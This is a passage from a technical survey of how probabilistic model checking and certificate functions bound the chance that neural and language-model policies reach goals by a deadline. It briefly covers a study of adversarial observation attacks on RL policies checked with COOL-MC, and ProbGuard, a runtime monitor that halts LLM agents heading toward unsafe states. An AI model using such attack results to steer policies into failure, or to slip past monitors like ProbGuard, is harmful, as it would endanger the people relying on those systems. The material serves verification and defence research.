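For the full model, the bound was 0.0605 after about 10 days on nine processor cores. It covers every modelled situation 40 seconds before the aircraft come close. In the slices that Katz and colleagues plotted, the bounds were only slightly above estimates from 1,000 simulations per starting point. Most of the remaining probability in those slices is therefore probably real risk in the model, not error from the cells. The model has the aircraft disobeying its advice quite often.

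Gracia and Lahijanian later showed why it helps to keep each random outcome separate, as Katz and colleagues do. In one of their examples, random disturbances send the system into one of two cells with probability 1/5, but it is unclear which. An interval MDP gives each cell its own probability range starting at 0, so in the worst case both can have probability 0. Their "set-valued" model keeps the probability of 1/5 for the pair and leaves open only which of the two cells the system enters. They prove that for the same cells this gives bounds at least as tight as those of an interval MDP. They design controllers and don't check neural policies, but the same transition rule can bound a neural policy's chance of reaching a goal by a deadline. Neither Katz and colleagues nor Bacci and Parker computed such a bound.

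### Why long horizons and many variables are hard

Boxes tend to grow at every step because they cannot represent how variables depend on each other. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees in the plane of angle and speed, roughly as a swinging pendulum does. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step turns this larger box, so the width grows by √2 again. After eight steps every real state is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Octagons avoid this error because their diagonal sides fit the turned square exactly.

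The network adds its own errors. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, traced them with an existing tool, Polar, on a task with two variables. Between the third and fourth steps, Polar's error margin grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47 for the network's output, but only from ±0.17 to ±0.46 for the system's movement. The errors compound because a wider range of possible actions leads to a larger region of possible states, over which the network is harder to approximate.

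Splitting the boxes limits this growth, as Marzari and colleagues note, but it leads back to state explosion. With 100 parts per variable, six variables give a trillion boxes. Splitting only the undecided boxes helps less when there are more variables. In the one-dimensional example above, only one box was undecided at any time. With four variables, the border between good and bad starts is a three-dimensional surface, and if each range has 1,000 parts, about a billion boxes may touch it.

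Katz and colleagues therefore expect their method to work for controllers that take a few physical measurements as input, but not for those that take images. Policies with memory are also difficult, because the contents of the memory become part of the state. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods that divide this memory into regions scale exponentially with its size. Dividing the range of each of 64 memory values into only two regions would give more than 10¹⁹ combinations. Certificate functions prove bounds without a finite model.

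### Training the policy on boxes

Much of the work in the methods so far goes into finding out what a network does inside a box of states. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing the training. The method divides the state space into a grid of cells beforehand, and the network receives only the limits of the current cell, both in training and in use. The network therefore picks the same action for every state in a cell, so the checker runs it once per cell and doesn't need to analyse its weights.

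Cell size is a compromise. Coarser cells clearly reduced the agent's reward on two of four control tasks, but made almost no difference on the pendulum. With fine cells, agents eventually earned about as much reward as conventionally trained agents.

Jin and colleagues checked properties without probabilities, in a model where each action has one outcome apart from a bounded disturbance. One property was that the car in the hill-climbing task eventually reaches the top. The checker proved this in 1,154 seconds after visiting 1.3 million cells, but only for a tiny starting region, with positions from −0.5001 to −0.5 and a speed of zero.

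This proof also implies a deadline. If a path could return to the same cell before reaching the top, it could loop forever, which the proof rules out. Every path therefore reaches the top without visiting any cell twice, within at most 1.3 million steps. A step-bounded query on the same model could have given a much lower limit.

The checker didn't finish the larger tasks, cartpole and a platoon of four cars. It stopped at its limit of 10 million cells after four to six hours. It had found no violation, but the remaining cells could still contain one.

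Tian and colleagues developed the idea further in a tool called BBReach. It tracks the set of reachable states from step to step, splits it along the grid, and gets one action from the network for each piece. It then merges neighbouring boxes, which adds a little error but keeps their number small. BBReach checks whether the agent reaches a goal region while avoiding an unsafe one, again without probabilities. If the whole reachable set lies in the goal region at step t, the agent meets a deadline of t steps from every state in the starting region.

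BBReach verified all 28 networks in the comparison, on tasks with two to six variables. Polar verified 24 and Verisig 2.0 verified 11, partly because Verisig 2.0 can't handle ReLU networks. Polar and Verisig 2.0 checked conventionally trained networks of the same size as BBReach's, so the problems weren't exactly the same. BBReach's running time hardly depended on the size of the network. On a car-following task with six variables, it took about 15 seconds on one core for both a small and a much larger network, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds.

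Both methods require control over the training, so they can't check a policy someone else has already trained. Neither study included random outcomes, but the minimum recursion for goals would work on such a grid without changing the network. Each cell would have one action, and the checker would only have to account for the cells each outcome can reach.

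## 2022 to 2025: exact checking of the states a policy visits

When an environment has discrete states, a checker can run the network in every state the agent may reach and record the action, so it doesn't need boxes. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that works this way. The tool takes an MDP written in PRISM's modelling language, a trained policy and a PCTL property. It builds the induced chain itself and passes it to Storm, which computes the probability.

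### One state at a time

One of the test tasks was Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with cells numbered from 0 in the top left corner to 15 in the bottom right. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach a frisbee in cell 15, and there are holes in the ice at cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. Each move goes in the intended direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. If a move would take the agent off the grid, it stays where it is.

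COOL-MC begins at cell 0 and queries the network for an action. Suppose it returns "left". The edge blocks movement to the left and upward, so the agent stays in cell 0 with probability 2/3 and slides down to cell 4 with probability 1/3. COOL-MC adds cell 4 to the model, queries the network for an action there, adds the possible successors, and continues until it finds no new states. It never computes the successors of "right" in cell 0, because this policy doesn't choose that action there.

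The finished chain for the trained policy had 14 states and 34 transitions, compared with 17 states and 152 transitions in the full MDP. The agent eventually fell into the water with probability 0.18, always from cell 6.

Gross and colleagues didn't set a deadline for this task, but the chain is small enough to add one. The following policy reproduces their figures: left in cells 0, 4, 6 and 10, up in 1, 2, 3 and 8, down in 9 and 14, and right in 13. Working back from the deadline gives its chance of reaching the frisbee in time:

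| Deadline (steps) | 6 | 20 | 50 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

This policy is careful but slow. In cell 0 it pushes against the edge until it slides down, which avoids the holes but wastes two moves out of three. A developer who saw only the 0.82 might greatly overestimate its performance at 20 steps.

### Network size and number of states

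COOL-MC calls the network once per reachable state and never analyses its weights. A larger network makes each call slower, but it doesn't make the problem harder in the way it does for methods that bound the network's output over a box. The architecture doesn't matter either. The number of states and transitions does, as the tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory showed:

| Task | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain | Building | Checking |
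|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 s | 0 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million | 1.00 million | 119 million | 29 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million | 1.77 million | 212 million | 52 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million | 2.99 million | 360 million | 89 million | 6,619 s | failed |

In the taxi task, the agent carries passengers and must not run out of fuel, and its policy visits only 3% of the states. In the collision task, the agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The three objects can be placed in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways, and the policy rules out hardly any of them, so the chain still contains a million states. The policy does remove about three quarters of the transitions, because it keeps only one action per state. That was enough to make checking possible, whereas Storm ran out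 of memory on the full MDP.

A deadline could reduce this work further. Only states the agent can reach within T steps affect the answer, so a program that explores the nearest states first could stop after T rounds. This would help most when the deadline is short and the environment is large.

Gross explains in the 2026 paper on writing network weights that when the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Deep statistical model checking counts such a run as stalled, so the two methods can report different success probabilities for the same network.

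### Failure within a fixed number of steps

Several studies with COOL-MC used step-bounded queries, mostly about failure. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) computed P=? [F≤100 collision], the probability that the agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps. They reported 0.1, but the correct value is almost certainly 0.01.

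The evidence comes from the paper's test of how much an attacker could raise this probability by shifting the observed position of one obstacle by one cell. The worst attack raises it to 0.87, and the paper lists the increase as 0.86, which implies a probability of 0.01 without an attack. A second query, about blackouts in a power grid, has the same problem. The paper gives its original probability as 0.2 and the effect of one attack as 0.98, but a probability can rise by 0.98 only if it starts at 0.02 or lower.

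In a later paper, also with the main title *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. The policy violated the safety requirement within the 20-year planning period with probability 3.5%, although the lowest achievable probability was 0%. The bridges' deterioration rates were invented for the demonstration, so the 3.5% doesn't apply to any real bridges.

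All of these are time-bounded safety properties. The agent in the collision task has no destination, so it can't have a deadline for reaching one. For tasks with a goal, such as Frozen Lake, the same tool could check a deadline property with a different query.

### Policies that choose at random

The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled randomised policies by following only the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this shortcut with an exact method. The program follows every action that has a positive probability and then combines the policy's probabilities with the environment's:

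P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a

If the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to state B with probability 0.2, this route adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

The table compares the shortcut with the exact method:

| Query | Likeliest action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road eventually | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
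| Crazy Climber: collides eventually | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the shortcut changed the probability of a collision from 1 to 0. When the climb has no time limit, a small chance of a wrong move is enough to make a collision certain. For example, a policy that collides with probability 0.001 at each step eventually collides with probability 1, but its probability of colliding within 15 steps is only 0.015. A step-bounded query would distinguish this policy from one that collides almost immediately.

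The exact method needs much more computation. In every test, the chain had as many states as the full MDP, so following the policy no longer excluded any states. This is probably common, because networks of this kind usually give even bad actions a tiny probability. The number of transitions also rises, to about 57 per state in the avoidance task.

### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) replaces the network with a language model. For each reachable state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current state, sends it to the language model, and reads an action from the reply. If the reply contains no valid action, the program uses a default action. The Frozen Lake prompt contains a list of the holes, a note that the ice is slippery, the agent's position and an instruction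 to choose one of four directions.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random. The experiments used fixed random seeds, so the same prompt always gave the same reply, which made the policy deterministic. Ollama, the software that ran the models, didn't provide the token probabilities that the exact method for randomised policies would need. The results therefore hold for one seed and one wording of the prompt, and changing either may produce a different policy.

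The test covered five small open models that ran on a local machine. They are now badly out of date, so their scores don't show what language models can do. In Frozen Lake the results were:

| Policy | Falls into water eventually | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
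| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Trained neural network | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

Mistral visited only 4 states, and any route from cell 0 to cell 15 passes through at least 7, so it never reaches the frisbee and misses every deadline. It still has the best result in the table on this property, ahead of the trained network.

The size of its chain shows that the policy chooses "up" in all four cells of the top row, because no other policy stays within 4 cells and never falls in. The agent pushes against the edge and slides left and right forever, which gives exactly the 10 transitions that Gross and colleagues report. Like a robot that stays parked in its charging bay, it avoids danger but never reaches its goal. One more query, P=? [F≤100 goal], would have revealed this.

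The same query would also have ranked the other four models low. A model that falls into the water with probability 0.96 can reach the frisbee with probability at most 0.04, whatever the deadline.

The other two tasks had similar gaps. In the taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. Each of their chains had 11 states and 11 transitions, forming a single path with no randomness, so they ran out within 10 steps. The other two never ran out, but the prompt didn't mention passengers and offered only the four directions, so the models weren't asked to finish a job. In a simplified stock market, three models never went bankrupt, but a trader can avoid bankruptcy there by never buying anything.

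Querying a language model for every action is slow. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, took about 15 minutes per state in Frozen Lake and didn't finish the stock market task within five hours. Llama 3.2 took about one second per state in the stock market task, for 691 states. At that speed, the million states of the collision task would take more than 11 days.

Gross avoids this problem by having much newer language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small neural networks, which COOL-MC then checks. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network achieved the highest probability that any policy could. The properties again concerned eventual success or staying safe on the way, without a deadline.

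Another of Gross's runs shows why the whole policy needs checking. The language model edited a network to match a list of optimal actions more closely, and agreement rose to 98.4% of the listed states. But after the edit, the network no longer met the safety requirement. A few wrong actions can matter a great deal if the agent often passes through the states where it takes them. After COOL-MC reported the violation, the language model repaired the network in one round.

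### Three requirements

Exact checking of this kind needs a written model of the environment, discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

The written model can differ from the environment in which the agent learned. COOL-MC can train a policy in one environment and check it in another, as in the Frozen Lake experiment, but it doesn't test whether the two match.

The memory requirement excludes recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next to keep track of what they have seen. It also excludes language-model agents that keep a history and call tools. In principle, the memory can become part of the state, but different histories rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so nearly every history needs its own state. With two possible outcomes per step, there can be about a million histories after 20 steps, so this works only for short deadlines.

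### Turning a network's memory into a few states

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) describes an earlier method that reduces the memory to a manageable size, for agents that can't observe the full state. In its introductory example, three states look the same to the agent, which has to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.9. A memoryless agent that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. With one bit of memory, the agent can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

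The method inserts a small additional network that compresses the recurrent network's memory into B values, each −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3ᴮ memory states. It then simulates many runs and records which action the network favours in each memory state and which memory state comes next. The resulting table is a finite-state controller. Combining this controller with the environment gives an ordinary Markov chain, on which the backward recursion for deadlines works unchanged.

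If the controller fails the check, the program examines the controller's choices in the states that matter most. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training there. Clear but wrong choices suggest that the controller needs more memory.

The largest task was a grid with 160,000 states and a moving obstacle. A controller with 9 memory states reached the target safely with probability 0.98, with no deadline for reaching it. The whole procedure took 8,173 seconds.

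This probability applies to the controller. The original network may act differently, because the compression discards information and the simulated runs may miss some situations. The simplest solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network.

Later work suggests that replacing a recurrent network with a finite-state controller often lowers performance only slightly. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted controllers for models with up to 520,000 states. On the largest model, the controllers succeeded with probability 0.58 and needed only three to five memory states. The recurrent networks succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.61 in simulation. Performance dropped more when one controller had to work in many versions of an environment.

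Another early method leaves the network unchanged, makes one copy of it for each step, and joins the copies into a single large network without memory. This suits deadline properties, since a deadline of T steps needs only T copies. However, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the method requires an environment that linear formulas can describe or approximate, and that it scaled poorly in the experiments.

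Marzari and colleagues still list recurrent policies as an open problem in their 2026 survey. Methods that divide a policy's memory into finitely many states may include states that no real history produces. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are also an open problem, partly because they take in histories of varying length.

The survey also finds that multi-step verification, which includes every deadline property, has no standard benchmarks. Its comparison of running times covers only tools that check single decisions. In the collision task, for example, one study found a probability of about 0.01 for a collision within 100 steps and another found 0.84, but they used different policies and possibly different grids, so comparing the two numbers doesn't establish which training method or checker is better.

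## 2022 to 2026: certificate functions for continuous systems

A certificate function assigns a number to every state. Inequalities about a single step limit what can happen over a whole rollout, so the method needs no finite model. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version that covers both reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states on the way.

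### Four inequalities

For a required probability ρ below 1, a continuous function V is a reach-avoid certificate if:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state
- V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state
- wherever the agent is outside the goal and V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ), the average of V after one more step is at most V(s) − c, for some fixed c > 0.

With ρ = 0.99, V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. A rollout becomes unsafe only if V climbs from at most 1 to at least 100, even though V falls on average. By Ville's inequality, at most one rollout in 100 can do this, because if more did, the average of V would rise above 1. The other rollouts can't continue forever without reaching the goal, since V would have to keep falling by c on average but can't go below 0. The agent therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.99.

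### From eventual arrival to a deadline

The amount c also limits how long arrival can take. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) derived time bounds from an earlier type of certificate without unsafe states, and the same argument works here.

Stop each rollout when it reaches the goal or when V reaches 1/(1 − ρ). Until then, every step lowers V by at least c on average. V starts at 1 or less and never becomes negative, so the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/c. By Markov's inequality, a rollout is still going after T steps with probability at most 1/(cT). It has stopped at the upper level with probability at most 1 − ρ. In all other cases it has reached the goal, so

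P(goal within T steps, safely) ≥ ρ − 1/(cT)

With ρ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, a guarantee of 0.95 requires 1/(cT) = 0.04, which means 2,500 steps.

Adding the two probabilities wastes some of the bound. If a share a of the rollouts has stopped at the upper level and a share b is still going, the falling average implies

a/(1 − ρ) + cT·b ≤ 1

The sum a + b is therefore at most the larger of 1 − ρ and 1/(cT), and the guarantee improves to the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/(cT). This lowers the 2,500 steps to 2,000.

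The result is still very loose. For example, the corridor robot needs two successful moves and succeeds at each attempt with probability 0.9. Let V be 1 at the start, 0.5 after one successful move and 0 at the ward. V then falls by 0.45 per step on average, and ρ can be 1 because there are no unsafe states. For a four-step deadline, the guarantee is 1 − 1/(0.45 × 4) = 0.44, while the true probability is 0.9963. The deadline would have to be 223 steps for the guarantee to reach 0.99.

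A different V would not help, because c can't exceed 1 divided by the average number of steps. A guarantee of 0.95 therefore requires a deadline at least 20 times the average duration, and 0.99 requires at least 100 times. Markov's inequality uses only this average, so the bound must also hold for systems with a few extremely long rollouts, even when none occur in this one.

In practice c is usually smaller than this limit, because the same c has to hold in every state, including those where the agent makes the least progress. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) compares a certificate's bounds with simulation results for a hopping robot that has to lose excess energy. The upper bound on the average time was 200 units, but the simulated average was 32.6. For the number of ground contacts, the bound was 1,144 and the simulated average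 was 13.8. The certificate proves eventual success with probability 0.9, and by the formula above it guarantees this only for deadlines of 2,000 time units or more.

Lechner and colleagues also give a bound whose error shrinks exponentially with T, if the change in V per step is limited. For the corridor robot, where V never changes by more than 0.5 per step, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of this kind that guarantees a probability of 0.99 after 7 steps.

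### One function for each remaining step

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, bound the deadline probability directly. They use a separate function Rₖ for each number k of steps left and keep it below the value that the backward recursion would give. Some slack is allowed, through nonnegative numbers αₖ and βₖ. The conditions are:

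- Rₖ(s) ≥ 0 everywhere
- Rₖ(s) ≤ 1 + αₖ in the goal
- Rₖ(s) ≤ αₖ in unsafe states
- R₀(s) ≤ α₀ in all other states
- Rₖ(s) ≤ E[Rₖ₋₁(s′)] − αₖ₋₁ + αₖ + βₖ in those other states, for k ≥ 1, where s′ is the next state
- R_T(s) ≥ γ in every starting state.

The agent then reaches the goal safely within T steps with probability at least γ − α_T − (β₁ + … + β_T). With no slack, Rₖ must be at most 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and no more than the average of Rₖ₋₁ elsewhere. Induction on k shows that Rₖ never exceeds the true probability. For the corridor robot, the recursion's values satisfy these conditions, so this method can give the exact probability, 0.9963.

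Mazouz and colleagues search for polynomials, which need the slack. Without it, Rₖ would have to be 0 throughout the unsafe region, and a polynomial that is 0 on a whole region is 0 everywhere. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the solver writes it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 1 = (x − 1)². Finding the coefficients for a given controller is then a convex optimisation problem, so the solver can't get stuck in a local optimum.

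| System | Variables | Deadline (steps) | Degree | Lower bound | Simulated success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 2 | 10 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 72 s |
| Linear map | 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 58 s |
| Room temperatures | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 453 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 59 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 20 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 263 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 30 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1,124 s |
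| Room temperatures | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 5,989 s |

The simulated rates use different deadlines. The linear map's simulation, for example, ran for 100 steps. In the worst case, computing time grows with the cube of T + 1 and the cube of the number of terms in each polynomial. For the aircraft, the computation took 19 times as long when the deadline increased from 10 to 30 steps.

These bounds are less certain than they look. A nonnegative polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit in some direction, so it can't stay below αₖ throughout an unbounded unsafe region. The solver can impose that condition only on a bounded region, but the normally distributed noise in the examples can push the state outside it. The paper's first one-dimensional example suggests that leaving states uncovered can make the bounds too high. As printed, the state jumps past the goal interval in about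 9% of rollouts and rarely returns, so the true probability is about 0.91, but the reported ten-step bounds are 0.98 and 0.99. A likely cause is that the listed regions leave out the states just beyond the goal, where nothing limits Rₖ. In the two- and three-dimensional examples, no bound exceeds the simulated success rate.

Mazouz and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation because it uses one function for all steps, but its conditions omit the limit on R₀. For a robot that never moves, a function that is 1 at the start and 0 in unsafe states can satisfy these conditions, and the method would then guarantee with probability 1 that the robot reaches a goal it never reaches. Results from this version therefore don't support a deadline claim. Both versions require polynomial controllers, so none of the experiments involved a neural policy.

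### Learning a certificate and checking it

Žikelić and colleagues handle neural policies by making V a neural network too. A program called the learner trains V to satisfy the four inequalities at a finite set of states, and can adjust the policy at the same time. A second program, the verifier, then uses a grid to check the whole state space. If it finds violations, the learner adds those states to its training set and retrains V, and the verifier checks again with a finer grid.

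The hardest inequality to check is the average decrease, because it has to hold between the grid points as well. The verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. With constants L_V for the certificate, L_f for the environment and L_π for the policy, moving the state by a distance τ changes the decrease by at most τK, where

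K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

If K is 100 and every state lies within 0.001 of a grid point, a decrease of more than 0.1 at every grid point proves a decrease everywhere. The verifier can't compute the average exactly, so it divides the noise into intervals, finds an upper limit for V on each, and averages these limits, weighted by the intervals' probabilities. It would also obtain the c needed for a deadline by recording the smallest proven decrease.

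When it could adjust the policy, the method proved eventual safe arrival with probability 0.933 for a two-dimensional linear system, 0.921 for a pendulum and 0.904 for an agent avoiding two obstacles, with a limit of three hours per task. In a separate test with briefly trained policies, it failed on all three tasks when the policy had to stay fixed. Allowing adjustments led to proofs of 0.967 for the linear system and 0.809 for obstacle avoidance, but the method still failed on the pendulum. The fixed policies may have been bad, since a failed search doesn't show whether the problem lies in the policy network or the certificate network.

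The check takes a lot of computation when the threshold ρ is high. V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) between the starting states and the nearest unsafe state. If these are one unit apart, L_V must be at least 99 for ρ = 0.99 and at least 999,999 for ρ = 0.999999. All else being equal, raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.999999 therefore requires a grid about 10,000 times finer, which in two dimensions means 100 million times as many points.

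In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. The required rise is then only 4.6 for ρ = 0.99 and 13.8 for ρ = 0.999999. This change, tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, and a grid refined only where needed let them verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

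They checked eventual arrival, but their condition also implies a much better deadline bound. If V is the logarithmic certificate, the average of e^V is multiplied by at most e^(−c) at each step, rather than just falling by a fixed amount. If e^V is at least m everywhere outside the goal, the probability that a rollout is still going after T steps is at most e^(−cT)/m. With ρ = 0.99, c = 0.01 and m = 0.1, a guarantee of 0.95 requires a deadline of 553 steps.

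### Different assumptions from boxes

Like the box methods, these certificates require a model of the environment with known probabilities, and they become computationally demanding as variables are added because the verifier divides the state space into cells. But the verifier checks only one step ahead from each cell. Errors therefore don't build up over time as they do when a program follows boxes from step to step, and the proof of eventual arrival has no time horizon.

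The grid check requires a bounded state space and a Lipschitz continuous policy. A network that chooses between pushing left and pushing right isn't Lipschitz continuous, because its action jumps where it switches from one to the other. MOSAIC can handle such policies but needs a finite list of random outcomes, while a certificate can cover continuous noise, such as a gust of any strength within a range.

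### When part of the environment changes

A certificate can remain useful after the environment changes. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, consider changes confined to a known region, such as a water spill in one room of a warehouse. Let m be the lowest value of the old certificate in that region. A rollout reaches a state with a value of m or more with probability at most 1/m, so even if every visit to the region ends in failure, the guarantee is still

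min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

If m is below 1, no guarantee remains. In one example, a robot moves between two rooms with a guaranteed probability of 0.88, which drops to 0.70 after an unknown change in a third room. The decrease c still holds in every state where V is below m, so the deadline bound still applies with the new probability in place of ρ. Lutz and colleagues didn't test deadlines.

The experiments covered 63 combinations of tasks and changed rooms. Training and checking a new certificate took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle reduced the computation roughly a thousandfold. On the two tasks whose original certificates had low values only in the start and goal rooms, the reused certificates guaranteed a probability of 0.65 on average, compared with 0.53 for new ones.

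For longer journeys through several rooms, VeRecycle can also choose a new route. In one case the spill reduced the guarantee for the original route to zero, but a route around it kept a guarantee of 0.34, the product of the guarantees for its four stages. Across seven possible locations of the change, the average guarantee was 0.38 for VeRecycle and 0.20 for new certificates. Training the old certificate further gave a slightly higher average of 0.42 but took longer.

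### Building the proof into training

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification for systems that move in continuous time with random disturbances. Its Hard-SAT method computes the worst possible violation of each inequality in every cell and trains the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere, so no separate check is needed. Hard-SAT splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a comfortable margin.

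Kong and colleagues compared it with an earlier method that trains first and checks afterwards. All the hard guarantees were for eventual safe arrival with probability 0.95. The task in this table comes in versions with different numbers of variables:

| Variables | Earlier method | Hard-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,911 cells, 54 s | 607 cells, 14 s |
| 3 | out of memory at 434,186 cells | 7,319 cells, 640 s |
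| 4 | not tried | 61,228 cells, 4,241 s |
| 5 | not tried | 342,208 cells, 114,282 s |

The last run took almost 32 hours. On a pendulum, Hard-SAT again needed fewer cells but took longer (423 seconds compared with 129). It can also train a policy and a certificate together, which took about 23 hours for a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft. Training requires V to fall at a minimum rate, so the deadline bound applies too, although Kong and colleagues didn't compute one.

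When there are more variables, the inequalities are checked only at random states. With a million samples, a ten-variable task took 94 seconds. The check shows, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the inequalities fail in at most 0.013% of the state space. This percentage is a share of the volume if the samples are uniform. The certificate's arrival probability of 0.999994 is proven only if the inequalities hold in the whole state space. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides 41% as long as those of the whole space takes up 0.013% of its volume, so the region where the inequalities fail could include a large obstacle or a place where the agent gets stuck.

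## Language-model agents and Markov chains learned from their logs

Most of the assumptions behind the earlier methods do not hold for a language-model agent that books a trip or repairs a program. Its next action can depend on every earlier message and tool result, so two runs almost never pass through the same state. There is also no model of how likely a website, a code repository or a colleague is to give each possible response. These two problems rule out the exact checks that worked for memoryless language-model policies on small grids.

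Sampling needs only independent rollouts, but each one is slow with a language model. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) timed two versions of Schelling's segregation model, in which about 320 simulated residents of a grid move until enough of their neighbours belong to their own group. Every resident follows a fixed rule in the original version, while one resident in the second version uses a small language model to classify its neighbours. The statistical model checker MultiVeStA needed 20 runs of each version. Those runs took about 2 seconds in total for the original and 8,917 seconds for the version with the language model, which made 61 model calls per run.

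Twenty runs were enough because the study estimated the average share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps, and this average hardly varies between runs. A deadline check gets only a yes or no from each run, so 20 successes in 20 runs show with 95% confidence only that the probability of meeting the deadline is at least 0.86. Showing that it is at least 0.99 would require 299 runs, all successful, which would take 37 hours at the same speed. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 would require 18,445 runs under Okamoto's bound, which would take 95 days.

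The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results, but this is weak evidence that the language model performed well, because one resident in 320 can directly change the share by only 0.003. In preliminary tests, two smaller models made mistakes or got stuck before finishing an answer, and a stuck run counts as a miss in a deadline check.

### Turning logs into a chain

One approach is to learn a small Markov chain from the agent's logs and check that chain. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict when an agent is heading for an unsafe state.

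An expert first chooses a few true-or-false statements that matter for safety. For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended, these could be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". Three statements have at most eight combinations of true and false, and each combination that can occur becomes an abstract state. ProbGuard then replaces each log entry with its abstract state.

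ProbGuard then counts transitions. If the logs contain 184 steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen", and 31 of them lead to "stove on, agent in the kitchen", the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 0.17. Some transitions may be possible even though they never occur in the logs, so ProbGuard normally adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert hasn't ruled out. This can change the estimates a great deal when there are few logs. If the agent has visited a state 30 times and four transitions are possible, a dangerous transition that has never happened gets a probability of 1/34, or about 0.03.

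PRISM then computes, for each abstract state, the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 abstract states.

This is a safety property without a deadline. ProbGuard can also check rules with a time limit, such as that a car starts moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. It adds a countdown to the chain and records a violation when the countdown runs out. A car that never comes to a green light satisfies this rule, so the rule doesn't set a deadline for reaching a goal. The backward recursion could also compute P=? [F≤T goal] on the same chain with almost no extra computation.

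### Safer agents that finish less

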